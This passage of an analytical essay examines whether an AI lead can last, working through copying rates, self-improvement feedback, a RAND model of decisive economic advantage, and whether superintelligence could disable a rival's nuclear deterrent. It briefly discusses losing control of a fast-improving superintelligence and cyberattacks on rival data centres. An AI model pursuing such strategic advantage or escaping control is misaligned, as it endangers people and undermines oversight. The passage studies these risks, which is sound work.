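The calendar lag can shrink even while the capability gap grows rapidly. Suppose f is 20% and the feedback starts from the follower's present level, so the leader begins with 29.4 units of extra capability to draw on. After a year the gap has grown almost fivefold, but the follower is only about 1.3 months behind, because the leader now covers in weeks what used to take years. If copying stopped altogether, the lag would rise towards twelve months. Whether the leader in the first case has pulled away depends on whether its advantage comes from being 138 units better or from reaching each capability level a few weeks earlier.

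Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks. They also think competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. In the equation, diminishing returns mean that f falls as capability rises. If f falls below δ and stays there, the gap no longer grows without limit. But the follower's own self-improvement isn't enough to close the gap, since the equation already includes it.

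A leader could also make f larger than δ by reducing δ. If it kept its best models for internal research, rivals couldn't distill them, and even modest feedback would widen the gap.

Evidence about f is scarce, partly because developers guard it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks its rivals still have something to learn from it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

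### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Other kinds of feedback besides self-improving AI could also outweigh copying. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies whose AI systems can do any work that people can. It tracks three gaps between the leading economy and the other: the quality of their AI technology, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have to run it on. It measures each gap in logarithms, so equal steps represent equal percentage differences.

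Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware, and more hardware allows still wider use. Against this, copying, imitation and rival investment wear the gaps down. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, the first loop is

yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − m × technology gap

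yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − n × deployment gap

Here β is the strength of learning from use, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and m and n are the rates at which the two gaps erode. (The report writes m and n as negative feedback terms.) The lead grows without limit if m is negative, meaning that the technology gap feeds on itself faster than it erodes. It also does so if

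βρ > mn

so a leader could pull away without any self-improving AI. When hardware limits how widely the leader can use AI, spending on hardware takes over. If μ is how strongly extra income raises hardware growth and *k* is how fast the hardware gap erodes, the lead then grows without limit if

βμ > m(k − μ)

Diffusion enters this model mainly through m, which Sytsma caps at 0.30 a year. The 13.3% a month in the gap equation corresponds to about 1.6 a year, more than five times as fast. This difference can determine whether a lead erodes or grows. With β and ρ at 0.5, the middle of the range Sytsma tested, and n at 0.2, a lead erodes if m is 1.6, because mn (0.32) exceeds βρ (0.25), but very slowly, at about 4% a year. If m is 0.30, the gaps grow at about 25% a year.

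The slower rate may be reasonable. Sytsma based it on how quickly research loses its value across an economy, which takes longer than matching a rival's test scores, and the 13.3% was itself an assumption. Still, a country that can copy the best AI models within months might close the technology gap much faster than the slower rate implies.

At the other end of the range, the technology gap reinforces itself at a rate of 0.5 per year, after accounting for copying. Sytsma got this figure by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress survives diffusion. No measurement supports the assumption that a quarter survives, and if only a tenth did, the figure would be about 0.2.

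Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth of the runs converged, and about half reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. Of the runs that reached that gap, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. For example, Sytsma drew the net feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made technology self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the draws.

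The results are more useful for comparing mechanisms. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap, and the others took longer. Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower waited until it was five times poorer, then tried to slow the leader's progress and restrict its hardware. Strong measures prevented that gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only about 12% with it.

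Sytsma notes that even a runaway lead in this model would level off at a very large but finite size if catch-up became disproportionately stronger as the gap widened. The model assumes that developers can keep their AI systems under control, and it represents trade, espionage and migration only through general erosion rates.

### Is there a finish line?

Copying matters much less if the race ends before the follower can use what it has copied. Arbel and Tokson say AI has no end point comparable to the first Moon landing. They want the public to debate any plan to make a lead permanent by disabling the rival.

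Stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet lithography used to print the most advanced chips have resisted copying for decades. Both depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI methods spread more easily, but advanced AI chips depend on that same lithography, so an AI lead that rests on compute could also be somewhat hard to copy.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but they set out what the case for one requires. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military power and undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If military power grew gradually, other countries could develop their own systems and keep rough parity. If they could see a decisive system coming, they might attack the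 leader's data centres before it was finished.

The rapid growth in capabilities that would make a lead decisive also makes the lead harder to use safely. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is highest when its capabilities grow extremely fast. The first country to build one might therefore lose control of it and gain nothing from being first.

Whether a short lead is enough also depends on whether the leader can use its advantage before the follower obtains the same capability or an adequate defence. With a six-month lag, a cyberattack on a rival's data centres might be fast enough, but building new factories and weapons probably wouldn't be. Keeping the system secret would give the leader more time. The leader would also have to be willing to act. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, but it didn't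 use that monopoly to prevent the Soviet bomb.

A short lead could be decisive, but only if several demanding conditions hold at once. It seems better to assume by default that rivals will copy a lead within months, though the evidence for this comes from a period when people still did most AI research.

### What evidence would favour each view

The chip restrictions and distillation safeguards of late 2026 partly test the first two explanations for a lasting lead. If Chinese developers stay about six months behind for another year or two despite having less compute, limited access to chips is a weaker barrier than it appears. If their lag grows, compute becomes a more likely explanation, although tighter distillation safeguards could produce the same result. Researchers should look at task length as well as success rates.

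The most useful sign of self-reinforcing progress would be faster gains in capability that extra staff and compute can't explain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and how a developer divides its compute. Those figures would help, but AI could do most of the research without speeding up progress much if the remaining human tasks became the bottleneck. To show that a lead was growing, researchers would also need the same figures for a follower.

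A credible demonstration that AI could locate or disable nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons would be strong evidence for a finish line, whereas high test scores are not specific enough. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, which makes such a demonstration less likely to come from hacking alone. Steady military gains that rivals matched within months would count against a finish line, as would defences that improved as quickly as attacks.
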